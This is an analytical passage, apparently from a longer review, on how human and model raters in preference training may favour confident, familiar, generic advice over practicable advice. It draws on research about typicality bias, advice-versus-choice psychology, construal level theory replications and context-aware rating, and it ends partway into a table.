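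Confident wording could mislead raters more. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesises that raters are more likely to believe confident statements. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a similar bias in model judges, which favour strongly confident answers over hedged ones. An answer that works for all three savers has to include conditions such as "if you have an account" and "if you're paid in cash", while Answer A just tells the reader what to do. A rater could easily mistake the conditions for a lack of confidence and mark down the answer that more people can use.

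Such effects persist when users rate answers to their own questions. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots' answers, warns that style affects votes and is hard to separate from genuine preference.

### Vague wording and familiar wording

Vagueness seems the feature closest to generic advice. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared vague answers, which made many broad claims, with specific ones, which explained fewer points in depth. The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. However, the questions were about research on language processing, and the three human judges were the paper's own authors. Experts can recognise an empty answer in their own field, but someone who has never had a high-interest loan may not recognise one about the tenant's debts.

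The bias is also fairly easy to reduce. After the researchers trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer was vague, padded or full of jargon, the models chose the vague version only 38.5% of the time. Their scores on a general test of reward models fell by about one point.

But a reward model that penalises vagueness can still score generic advice highly. Answer A names a day, a type of account and a target of three to six months' expenses, yet it is worded the same way for almost everyone. Detail can even make advice harder to follow, because each detail may be something else the reader needs to have. Penalising vagueness would count against answer G ("put aside whatever you can"), which the Borda count favoured, but it wouldn't help B in particular and might simply put A first.

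Familiarity is probably a better proxy for genericness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the term typicality bias for people's tendency to favour text that resembles what they have often read before. They looked for it in HelpSteer, an older dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how likely a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) was to write each answer. They then fitted the formula

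r = r_true + α × log p,

where r is the answer's score, r_true is its actual usefulness and p is its probability under the base model. If familiarity made no difference, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07.

Training can magnify this preference. As the previous section explained, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where β sets how hard training pushes. Putting the formula for r into that expression makes the new probability proportional to

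p^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × r_true).

If two answers, A and B, are equally useful, the second factor is the same for both and they differ only in familiarity. Suppose the base model is four times as likely to write A as B, and αβ is 2. After training, A is 64 (4³) times as likely as B, although no rater thought it more useful.

Some of α could reflect real merit, because when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer, and raters are right to reward clarity. Familiar advice is also often practicable, since people tend to repeat what has worked for them. But most of those people probably had bank accounts, so what worked for them may not work for the labourer.

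The evidence on model judges is mixed. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a familiar knowledge bias, in which judges favour common sayings and well-known facts over answers that do exactly what the prompt asked. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found little sign that later training creates this kind of preference. They followed two families of small models through training and had each version judge 200 pairs of short stories. When they asked which story was better, they estimated that training raised no judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point, with an upper limit of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

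### Advice judged by people who have read the asker's story

People who want advice on Reddit often describe their circumstances in detail, and other users vote on the replies. Three studies have used these posts to evaluate advice from models.

In the earliest study, *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to compare the top-voted reply to each of 200 recent posts with one written by a model. Workers preferred the best model's advice only 14.5% of the time, and GPT-3's 4% of the time. These models often misread the post, which is much less of a problem today. The more interesting result now comes from a simple baseline program, which joined a sympathetic sentence to a piece of stock advice, such as getting a lawyer immediately, and won 2.5% of comparisons. So raters can reject generic advice when they know the situation and have a good specific answer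 next to it. This was an easy test, though, because the program picked its advice at random from a few options for each topic.

The workers also labelled the advice that lost. If it wasn't helpful, they said whether it might help in some other situation or would never help anyone. The first label roughly describes situation-specific advice given to the wrong person, and ordinary preference ratings have no such label.

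Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AdvisorQA*, used votes as the ratings. Their dataset has 10,350 questions, with an average of 164 votes per discussion. They trained a small reward model on the votes, then took 300 pairs of replies where it disagreed with GPT-4 about which reply the voters had preferred. Annotators picked the main reason the winning reply was better from a list of seven, including "actionability and practicality". They tended to pick empathy, actionability and creativity where the reward model was right, and ethics, readability and constructiveness where GPT-4 was right. This suggests that the votes contained information about practicality that GPT-4 missed. The evidence is indirect because the annotators were inferring why other people voted as they did, and nobody checked whether the askers could carry out the advice.

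More recent models have beaten the top-voted replies. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) collected four replies to each of 50 posts from a forum about self-discipline: the top-voted comment, another highly ranked comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Without knowing who wrote each reply, 161 teachers, coaches, counsellors, human resources staff and others whose work involves giving advice rated it on six statements, then ranked all four replies twice. The researchers call these judges experts but acknowledge that they may not technically be. Both models beat both human comments on all six statements and in both rankings.

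The six statements covered effectiveness, clarity and thoroughness, support and respect, fit to the person's situation, flattery, and whether the judge would return to the adviser. Two of these are close to practicability. Advice that fits the person's "unique situation or needs" should be something they can do, but a reply could mention every detail in the post and still recommend something they can't afford. A judge who rates advice as likely to be effective may be thinking about what happens if the person manages to follow it.

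For the second ranking, judges considered which reply would be most beneficial in the long run, taking into account feasibility, motivation and sustained benefits. But they were also told to imagine the person following the advice consistently for the next few months, which assumes that the person could. The models' lead over the human comments grew in this ranking, but this can't count as evidence that their advice was more practicable.

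A second study by Kumar and colleagues shows how length could affect such results. A model revised the top-voted human comments, which averaged 113 words. Its own revisions averaged 317 words, while those that followed suggestions from judges with relevant experience averaged 120. Another 49 judges compared both kinds of revised comment with revised GPT-4o answers. Overall, they ranked the 317-word comments first and the 120-word comments last. When they considered long-term benefit, the GPT-4o answers moved ahead of the long comments, but the short ones were still last. The two kinds of revision differed in more than length, so this doesn't prove that length decided the ranking, though the result looks a lot like that of the word game.

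### Do raters have a stable preference to report?

All of this assumes that a rating expresses an opinion the rater actually holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't. They note, for example, that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Only the third is judging anything like practicability. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the difference, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will rate consistently.

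Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for raters who contradicted themselves. In one dataset of chatbot ratings, the same person's scores for nearly identical prompts and answers differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In another, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure for similar prompts was 36%. One rater saw a "Hello" and the same stock greeting in reply three times, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of 44 contradictory ratings of identical content as non-attitudes, meaning responses from people who have no opinion but must answer anyway.

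A greeting gives a rater nothing to judge. With the savings question, the rater can judge qualities such as clarity, but nothing in the question shows whether the asker can follow answer A. If the form required a score for practicability, many raters would probably give one anyway, just as this rater scored the greeting.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain these contradictions, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They also found that the errors don't simply cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the rest, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They haven't shown that removing these raters produces a better reward model, and their data on contradictions aren't specifically about advice.

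Collecting more ratings makes their average more reliable, but it doesn't correct an assumption that the raters share. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that agreement between single raters of text was 0.241, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Moderate reliability would take about three times as many ratings, and good reliability nine times as many. But if nine raters all picture a salaried worker, their average will be very reliable and will still favour A when the labourer asks.

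### Did ratings make model advice generic?

Some direct evidence suggests that models give generic advice when people tell them little. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) describes a study in which economists at Stanford and MIT had 1,000 people write requests for financial advice, then gave the requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The answers mentioned liquidity, or how easily someone can get at their money, 83% of the time, though only 6% of users had raised it. People with low financial literacy wrote less about their finances in their prompts and got less personalised advice. In a simulation of people's working lives, following that advice left them nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60.

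The simulation measured how well the model's advice worked for virtual people who followed it, many of whom retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. Some may never have heard the advice or may not have wanted to follow it, but others may have had no money left to save, and a simulation like this can't distinguish between these cases.

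The study doesn't show that ratings caused the generic advice either. Tim de Silva, one of the economists, suggests that models recommend saving because so much of their training text says people save too little. Researchers need to compare the same model before and after it trains on ratings to find out what the ratings contribute.

Several studies have compared the variety of models' output across training stages, but no such comparison exists for generic advice. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with poems, and Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable stories were to an unrelated model. All the models were trained first to imitate example answers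 and then on preference pairs. The table shows the variety remaining after each stage as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Study | Model | Measure | After imitation | After preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tulu 3 | Variety of poems | 46% | 24% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety on 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think | Variety on 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
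| Nik Khah and Bahreini | OLMo 2 | Unpredictability of stories | 91% | 93% |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini | Zephyr | Unpredictability of stories | 75% | 76% |

In every row, most of the loss of variety happened during imitation, before any training on preference pairs. Preference training then removed a lot more variety in two cases, a little in one, and made the stories slightly less predictable in the other two. Karouzos and colleagues link the differences to the training data. Olmo 3 Think imitated only two other models and lost the most variety at that stage. Olmo 3 Instruct started from that narrowed version, trained on answers from more sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety.

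Even so, ratings may still be partly responsible. The example answers often come from other chatbots that have had preference training, so a new model may learn raters' tastes by imitating those answers. But model judges supplied some of Olmo 3's preference pairs, so people's tastes can't explain all of the later losses.

In the one comparison that used advice, RLHF instead made the advice more varied. Kim and colleagues trained two models on Reddit replies and then used RLHF with the reward model based on votes. Word overlap between each model's own pieces of advice fell from 0.47 to 0.40 in one and from 0.46 to 0.40 in the other. The voters had read a detailed account of each asker's situation, which may have mattered, but the study didn't test this.

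Variety is also an imperfect measure of what the savers need. A model that always gave the labourer answer B would have no variety on that prompt, but its advice would be right. A better test, which none of these comparisons ran, would ask each version of a model the savings question three times, once with each saver's circumstances, and check whether the advice changed to suit them.

Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Tulu model, after preference training, for several poems at once with a probability for each, they got about two thirds of the base model's variety, compared with 24% when they asked for one poem at a time. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone, but they tested switching off the model's written reasoning, not asking for several answers at once. If the same is true of advice,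 a chatbot that always recommends the automatic transfer may still suggest the savings group when someone asks it for five different ways to save.

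## Do people give obstacles too little weight when judging for someone else?

A rater may know that the labourer has no bank account and still prefer the automatic transfer, because opening an account seems easy when someone else has to do it. Psychologists have looked for this kind of misjudgement by giving two groups the same dilemma and asking one group to choose for themselves and the other to advise or choose for someone else. If the second group gives less weight to effort, cost and travel, raters may do so too.

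Much of this research draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed in the late 1990s. According to the theory, people's mental picture, or construal, of something gets more abstract as the thing gets more distant. Something can be distant because it is far off in time or space, unlikely to happen, or happening to someone else. A year before a wedding, a guest may think of it as a celebration of the couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Abstract pictures draw attention to desirability (how good the result would be), and concrete ones to feasibility (how hard it would be to achieve). Another person's problem is more distant than one's own, so the theory predicts that advisers will think more about desirability and less about feasibility than they would for themselves.

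### Advisers and choosers compared

*Desirability or Feasibility* (Lu, Xie and Xu, 2013) tested this prediction in five experiments. In one of them, people decided between a better restaurant two hours away and a worse one nearby. The better restaurant was picked by 17 of the 27 people advising someone else and 3 of the 26 choosing for themselves. The groups were small, so the gap could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Advisers also leaned towards desirability in what they asked about and remembered. That may matter as much as the choice, since someone who never thinks about the journey won't notice when a recommendation leaves it out.

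Danziger, Montal and Barkan (2012), in *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice*, studied a related trade-off between idealistic options, which prioritise values and self-fulfilment, and pragmatic ones, which prioritise practical concerns. In their first experiment, students read about two possible partners for a graded assignment. Ben usually finishes on time but doesn't always make people comfortable giving their opinions. Adam usually makes people comfortable giving their opinions but doesn't always finish on time. Of the students choosing a partner for themselves, 52.4% chose Adam, while 76% of advisers recommended him. The table lists this result with the restaurant experiment and three more comparisons from Danziger and colleagues.

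| Decision | Option counted | Advisers | Choosers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant | Better, but two hours away | 63% | 12% |
| Study partner | Pleasant, but sometimes late | 76% | 52% |
| Career | Medical school instead of a well-paid job | 69% | 43% |
| Helping a doctoral student | Volunteering without pay | 100% | 36% |
| Dilemma recalled from life | The idealistic option | 51% | 35% |

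The last two rows involve real decisions. In the volunteering study, 83 students played an online guessing game with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Partway through, the partner asked some students (the choosers) whether they would volunteer for a doctoral student's experiments, and asked the others (the advisers) whether she should volunteer. When the sessions were the following week, advisers recommended giving 44 minutes on average, and choosers offered 6. When the sessions were three months away and would probably never happen, advisers recommended 39 minutes and choosers offered 27.

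Danziger and colleagues take this as support for construal level theory, reasoning that advisers are already distant from the decision, so extra distance has little effect on them. A simpler reading is that a commitment places little burden on choosers if they will probably never have to carry it out, and none on advisers whether or not it is carried out.

In the other study of real decisions, students recalled a dilemma they had faced or had advised a friend about. All the advice they recalled had gone to close friends or family, so knowing someone well doesn't remove the gap. It may narrow it, since *The impact of desirability and feasibility considerations for self and others* reports that the difference between self and other shrinks as the relationship gets closer. A rater is much more distant than a friend or relative from a stranger who typed seven words about saving.

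Every option in the table was possible, however. Someone with a free evening and a car can get to the distant restaurant, and the biology graduate had a place at medical school. These experiments therefore measure how much weight people give to cost and effort, which is only part of practicability. Losing a day's pay to go to the bank is such a cost for the labourer, but a missing identity document could make it impossible to open an account. Advisers might take an absolute barrier more seriously than an inconvenience, but none of these experiments tested this.

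Danziger and colleagues describe an older study that comes closer to real advice. In it, Furby, Fischhoff and Morgan (1991) compared how women and male professionals viewed ways to reduce the risk of sexual assault. Both groups cared equally about safety, but the women were more sensitive to the daily burdens the precautions would place on them, such as restrictions on where they could go. The groups also differed in sex, training and much else, so the study can't isolate the effect of having to follow the advice. Still, it shows that expertise in a problem doesn't guarantee sensitivity to the burdens of solving it.

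### Do advisers fail to notice obstacles, or discount them?

The two possibilities call for different remedies, and one of the experiments by Danziger and colleagues helps to separate them. They asked 130 students to list reasons for and against volunteering three hours a week with a food charity, then to say whether they would do it themselves (choosers) or recommend it to someone else (advisers). Advisers listed more reasons in favour than choosers did (3.1 versus 2.6 on average) but about the same number against (2.3 in both groups). Advisers thought of the obstacles just as easily, but had more reasons to set against them. They were also much more inclined to recommend volunteering than choosers were to do it.

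This is a bad sign for ratings, because it suggests that a rater could name the difficulty if asked and still prefer the answer that ignores it. But the scenario mentioned the main drawback, less time for work and study, so listing it took no imagination. A rater reading answer A would have to think of the difficulty without being told.

Other researchers explain the discounting by differences in feelings rather than by distance. Polman and Vohs (2016) write that people encouraging a friend to go on a blind date tend to imagine how exciting it could be, while people deciding whether to go themselves imagine an awful evening with a bore. Fear and embarrassment affect the person who will feel them more than they affect an onlooker. Guilt may work similarly. In *Hedonic products for you, utilitarian products for me*, people expected to feel less guilty about a treat when choosing it for someone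 else. Danziger and colleagues picked unemotional dilemmas to rule out feelings as the cause, but choosing between medical school and a good salary still involves feelings.

Laura Kray, who studied career and course decisions, suggested that advisers recommend what they think most people would prefer, while people choosing for themselves follow their own tastes. Danziger and colleagues disagree, but if Kray is right, advising in itself leads people towards generic advice. A rater who asks what most people would want will pick the automatic transfer even when the prompt describes someone unusual.

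Advice can also become harder to follow because advisers keep adding things to do. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), Gabrielle Adams and colleagues found that people asked to improve something tend to add to it. When a new university president invited suggestions, only 11% involved removing an existing rule, practice or programme. In one experiment, participants earned a dollar for strengthening a Lego structure, minus ten cents for each brick they added. Removing one brick was the cheapest solution, and 41% used it. When the instructions pointed out that removing bricks was free, 61% did.

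The same habit in a chatbot or a rater would hurt people with little time or money to spare. The tenant may already be saving a little each month, and the best advice may be to stop until the loan is paid off. A longer list of things to start doing can still look more helpful, as it did to players of the word game. The tenant might be able to do any one item on that list but not all of them.

### Imagining the other person's position

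If advisers discount obstacles because they feel remote from the problem, they should give obstacles more weight when they feel closer to it. Danziger and colleagues tested this with the career dilemma, asking 81 students to advise a biology graduate choosing between seven years of medical school and a well-paid job. Before answering, half of the students imagined what they would advise, and the other half imagined what they would choose for themselves. In the first group, 75% recommended medical school, compared with 54% in the second. The researchers conclude that advisers don't spontaneously consider what they would do themselves.

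In a separate experiment, some advisers first answered four questions about how to stay healthy, each building on the previous answer (such as "by exercising", then "by jogging"). This supposedly unrelated task got them thinking about means. Of these advisers, 45% then recommended medical school, compared with 69% of those who had done no such task. Questions about why health matters made no difference to the recommendations.

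Neither result is strong. With no real effect, gaps this large would still appear in about 3% to 5% of experiments, and several of the paper's other results are nearly as close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The results also show only that the advice moved towards what choosers pick. The biology graduate was hypothetical, so they can't show whether the advice suited that person any better.

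Dana and Cain (2015), in *Advice versus choice*, nevertheless recommend something similar. They suggest that people seeking advice should ask "What would you do?" instead of "What should I do?", and that advisers should assume the other person shares their tastes unless they have strong evidence that the person is unusual. They reason that most people are in the majority on most matters, so guessing that others are like oneself is usually right.

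On the savings question, that reasoning works for a salaried asker but not for the labourer. Salaried raters who were asked what they would do themselves would say they'd set up the transfer, and might even think about which app to use. But thinking concretely about their own lives would bring their own obstacles to mind, not the labourer's. A rater who has been paid in cash would be more useful for judging advice to someone without an account than one who has thought hard about their own payday.

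Asking raters to imagine being the labourer may not make their judgments more accurate. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether imagining another person's perspective helps people understand that person. In a preliminary survey of 336 people, about 68% expected it to. Across 25 experiments, participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, tried to spot lies, and predicted what their partners would like. Some were told to imagine being the other person. This made them less self-centred but not consistently more accurate. If anything, accuracy fell slightly, and in some cases confidence rose.

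Reducing a bias can lower accuracy because the bias may have been a good guide. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on married couples, who would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them. When people set aside their own view, they may rely instead on what they already believe about the other person, which may be no more accurate.

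In the final experiment, talking to the other person made judgements more accurate, but imagining their perspective did not. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of how people judge other minds, also suggests that asking is the most widely effective method, and adds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective one. A rater who has carefully imagined the labourer's day may therefore wrongly feel better informed.

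These tests measured how well people read others' thoughts, feelings and tastes. Obstacles are often easier to infer than moods, and a rater told that a labourer earns cash by the day might work out quite a lot by thinking it through. But the rater can't work out that way whether the labourer has a trustworthy relative or a savings group nearby. They would have to ask someone, and ordinary preference rating doesn't let them.

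### Does the theory hold up?

The experiments on advice used small groups of students, and many rely on construal level theory, which has recently done badly in large replications. The largest was the Construal Level International Multilab Replication (CLIMR), in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues published the results in April 2026 as *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*.

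CLIMR tested the theory's central claim, that distance makes thinking more abstract. Participants read a list of activities and picked one of two descriptions for each. "Locking a door", for example, could be described as "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) or "securing the house" (abstract). Some participants imagined doing these things tomorrow and others next year. Separate experiments varied how far away a new home was, how likely a friend was to move house, and whether the person doing the activities resembled the participant.

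The researchers measured each effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Positive values fit the theory.

| Kind of distance | Earlier estimate in the study copied | CLIMR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | no single original | 0.03 |
| Social | no single original | −0.27 |

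Moving the activities from tomorrow to next year raised the average number of abstract descriptions people chose, out of 19, by about a third of one description. An experiment would need nearly 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, but half of the earlier experiments had 70 or fewer.

The result for social distance matters most here, and it was the opposite of what was predicted: people described the actions of someone similar to them more abstractly. A 24-year-old British woman, for instance, might picture either Hannah, aged 26, with a similar education and shared interests, or Paul, aged 44, with neither. Calderon and colleagues traced the result to a flaw in the questionnaire, whose abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer ("securing the house" is more flattering than fiddling with a key). After they adjusted for this, the effect was 0.006, which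 is practically zero. However, the experiment compared two other people, while the advice studies compare another person with oneself, which may be a bigger difference in social distance.

Defenders of the theory have replied. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* objects that many participants were inattentive or weren't native speakers of the language used, that some translations altered the meaning, and that some manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. It also reports that a reanalysis and a new replication both found an effect of distance in time. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, raises questions about measurement and recommends that researchers revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of accepting or rejecting them outright.

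Inattention probably doesn't explain much. About 17% of participants failed a question about what they had been told to imagine, but excluding them hardly changed the estimates. The questionnaire can also detect abstraction, since telling people directly to think abstractly or concretely produced an effect of 1.42 in the project's pretests. The reanalysis concerns time, though, so it provides little evidence about advising a stranger.

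CLIMR doesn't show that advisers weigh obstacles properly, because it measured only abstraction. When its organisers looked for studies to repeat, they deliberately left out those that measured the weight people give to feasibility and desirability. The gap between advice and choice could be real even if the theory's explanation of it is wrong. The result might arise simply because advisers don't have to drive to the restaurant themselves.

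A second project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), gives more reason to doubt the experiments themselves. It describes repeating 20 studies sampled from the literature on the theory, with groups two and a half times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate. The public summary doesn't list the studies, so it is unclear whether any compared advisers with choosers, but the advice studies come from the same literature and used similarly small groups. The direction of the advice studies' findings is more believable than the size, because five different dilemmas all gave a gap in the same direction and the real volunteering decision gave one of the largest. A careful repetition with a few thousand people would probably find smaller gaps than the table shows.

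### When the outsider is right

When people advise others differently from how they choose for themselves, the difference doesn't show which judgment is wrong. People facing the decision may exaggerate the obstacles out of fear or impatience, and an adviser who gives little weight to two hours in a car may be the better judge of whether the dinner is worth it.

Williams (2021), in the law review article *Advice*, argues at length that people can reason better for others than for themselves. Three-year-olds who can't resist eating a treat now will still advise someone else to wait for a bigger one. In a study using a riddle about a prisoner escaping from a tower, fewer than half of people solved it when they imagined being the prisoner, compared with two thirds when they imagined someone else there. Williams also argues that advisers search for information more sensibly and cope better when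 there is too much of it.

Outsiders can even predict some facts about a person's life better than the person can. Williams's examples include exam grades, losing a job, giving to charity and dying of a heart attack. This matters for advice because judging whether a plan is practicable partly means predicting whether the person will carry it out. The salaried worker may sincerely promise to move money into savings by hand each month, but a friend who has seen that promise broken before will recommend the automatic transfer.

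But Williams is mainly defending advice from friends and family, who have watched the person for years, while a rater has only a single prompt. Most of the faults that outsiders correct are also faults of motivation, such as impatience or wishful thinking, which affect whether people do what they can. Being detached from the problem doesn't help a rater know that the labourer has no account. If the labourer says "I can't open one", an outsider who has learned that people exaggerate their difficulties could wrongly dismiss a real obstacle, which would be particularly unhelpful.

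Advisers can also be too cautious. Dana and Cain describe a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which people took fewer risks when choosing for others than for themselves. The difference appeared almost entirely in choices where the other person could lose something. Female obstetricians and gynaecologists, for example, advised patients to have mammograms earlier and more often than they had them themselves. One likely reason is that advisers fear blame. People rarely get into trouble for being too careful on someone else's behalf, and they worry about being judged even by anonymous people.

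This seems to conflict with the behaviour of the idealistic advisers, who recommended medical school and evenings spent volunteering. Dana and Cain suggest that advice shifts towards whatever society approves of. People are more willing to recommend social risks, such as asking someone on a date, than to take them, but they rarely advise others to take more risks with health or safety than they would take themselves. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) designed experiments around this contrast in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, comparing romantic dilemmas with ones about physical safety.

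Caution and inattention to obstacles could both lead raters to favour answer A on the savings question. Saving in a bank is respectable, and nobody blames the rater if the labourer never opens an account. A rater who recommends handing cash to a relative could be blamed if the relative spends it. A cautious rater pays close attention to what could go wrong after someone follows the advice, which is different from checking whether they can follow it.

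### From advising to rating

None of these studies asked people to compare two written answers, so applying them to ratings takes some guesswork. If raters behave like advisers, the effect on a reward model could be large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model trained on the advisers' picks in the career dilemma would score medical school 0.82 points above the job, while one trained on the choosers' picks would score it 0.29 points below.

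Some features of rating should make the gap wider. The rater is judging for a stranger, never learns what happened and doesn't live with the consequences. Danziger and colleagues expected larger differences on internet forums, where people advise others they know little about. Their scenarios also described the obstacle, whereas answer A doesn't mention what opening an account involves, so a rater has to think of the obstacle before they can weigh it.

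Other features of rating could narrow the gap. Telling somebody what they should do invites idealism, while a rater judges which text is better and may feel no pull towards the admirable option. Many prompts involve no ideals. Raters may also get practical instructions, and they see two answers side by side. A salaried rater who reads answer B after answer A is reminded that some people are paid in cash and keep their savings with a relative, and may then judge the automatic transfer differently.

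## Does describing the user's situation change the verdict?

If raters prefer the automatic transfer because they don't know that the labourer has no bank account, the obvious remedy is to tell them. Three groups of researchers have tested whether this changes ratings by comparing context-blind rating, in which a judge sees only the question and the answers, with context-aware rating, in which the judge also sees a description of the person who asked. A reward model trained on context-aware ratings would need the description too, because otherwise the ratings would depend on information it didn't have.

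### Ratings with and without follow-up answers

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) started with 3,580 questions from collections used to compare chatbots. Three language models all labelled 1,881 of them as needing more context. Whether coffee is good for you, for example, depends on whether you have high blood pressure. For each question, a model wrote roughly nine follow-up questions and picked answers that together described one consistent, imaginary person. For a question about a five-day trip to Switzerland, the follow-ups covered the traveller's budget, companions and favourite activities.

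The researchers then compared three pairs of chatbots in three settings:

- No context: neither the chatbots nor the judges saw the follow-up answers, which is the usual practice.
- Judges only: the chatbots answered the bare question, but the judges saw the follow-up answers.
- Both: the chatbots and the judges saw them.

Paid participants gave 2,700 ratings, with three people judging each comparison, and model judges rated a much larger set. The table shows the first chatbot's lead, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

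| Chatbots | Judges | No context | Judges only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | Models | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 | Models | +16 | −6 | +28 |

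Malaviya and colleagues emphasise that context can reverse the ranking of two chatbots, but among human raters this happened only when the chatbots also had the context and so gave different answers. When only the judges saw the context, which is closer to telling a rater about the labourer while leaving answers A and B unchanged, human raters still preferred the same chatbot in each of the three pairs. Model judges changed their favourite in all three, although one pair had started out tied.

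This doesn't show that context had no effect on people's verdicts. Each human figure comes from only 80 to 93 comparisons, so it could be off by about 20 points in either direction. A lead can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, if equal numbers change in each direction. In the Claude and Llama pair, ties rose from 4% to 18% when only the raters had context, possibly because neither default answer suited the person described. A rater who learns about the labourer and then has to compare two versions of the automatic transfer would probably call it a tie too.

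Raters also agreed more when they had context. Agreement, measured as the share of the three votes that matched the majority, rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points when only the raters had context, and by 3 to 9 points when the chatbots had it too. Only the largest of these six increases was statistically significant. Agreement without context was low, at 66% to 71%; three people choosing at random between the first answer, the second answer and a tie would average 63%. When only the judges had context, agreement among model judges rose by 8 to 11 points, again a larger change than among people.

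When judges saw the user's context, the share of their explanations that relied on surface features such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This is encouraging, since judges otherwise tend to reward these features, which have little to do with whether advice is practicable. But before choosing, the context-aware judges also marked whether each response met each condition in the follow-up answers, so some of the drop may come from working through a checklist. Many of those conditions concerned the format or level of detail the person wanted, which has no bearing on what they can do.

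### Whom default answers suit

The judges-only setting can also show which people an answer suits when the chatbot knows nothing about the user. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro score how relevant GPT-4o's default answers would be to different kinds of people. It gave higher scores for people in Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

The finding on income is the most relevant to the savers but has the weakest support. The researchers collected human ratings on 25 questions for each of three characteristics, and their correlation with Gemini's ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. They say the conclusion needs stronger agreement between people and models. Most participants were also from the US and UK, so they may not have known what a poor person elsewhere could use.

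Assumptions about place are easier to check because they are visible in the text. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that when nobody specified a currency, models gave about 80% of money figures in US dollars and 17% in the local currency. In *LUCid* (2026), most answers to location-dependent questions assumed a Western setting, and the models rarely pointed out that the answer might differ elsewhere. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the language of a question affects which country's rules a chatbot applies. An English speaker living in Germany could get a fluent explanation of unemployment insurance they have no right to claim.

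Naming the user's country doesn't always make the advice more practicable. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) examined career advice for ten African countries, with the country stated in the prompt. The models still tended to recommend LinkedIn for finding work, and cloud computing platforms that need dependable infrastructure. A labourer who tells a chatbot where they live might likewise be advised to use automatic transfers.

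Raters who aren't given a description of the user also have to make assumptions about that person. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that people rating the safety of AI-generated images had to decide for themselves who might be at risk. The researchers couldn't tell whether raters from different backgrounds had different people in mind. If a chatbot's advice only suits someone with a salary, and the rater also pictures someone with a salary, the rating won't reveal that the advice depends on having one.

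### Safety scores for people with little to fall back on

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) focused on people whom bad advice could seriously harm. They recruited professionals in finance and health care to invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each client's profile listed 14 facts, including income, debt, family, health and skill with technology. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that contained no personal details, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with each client's profile. The table averages the scores across the three chatbots.

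| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
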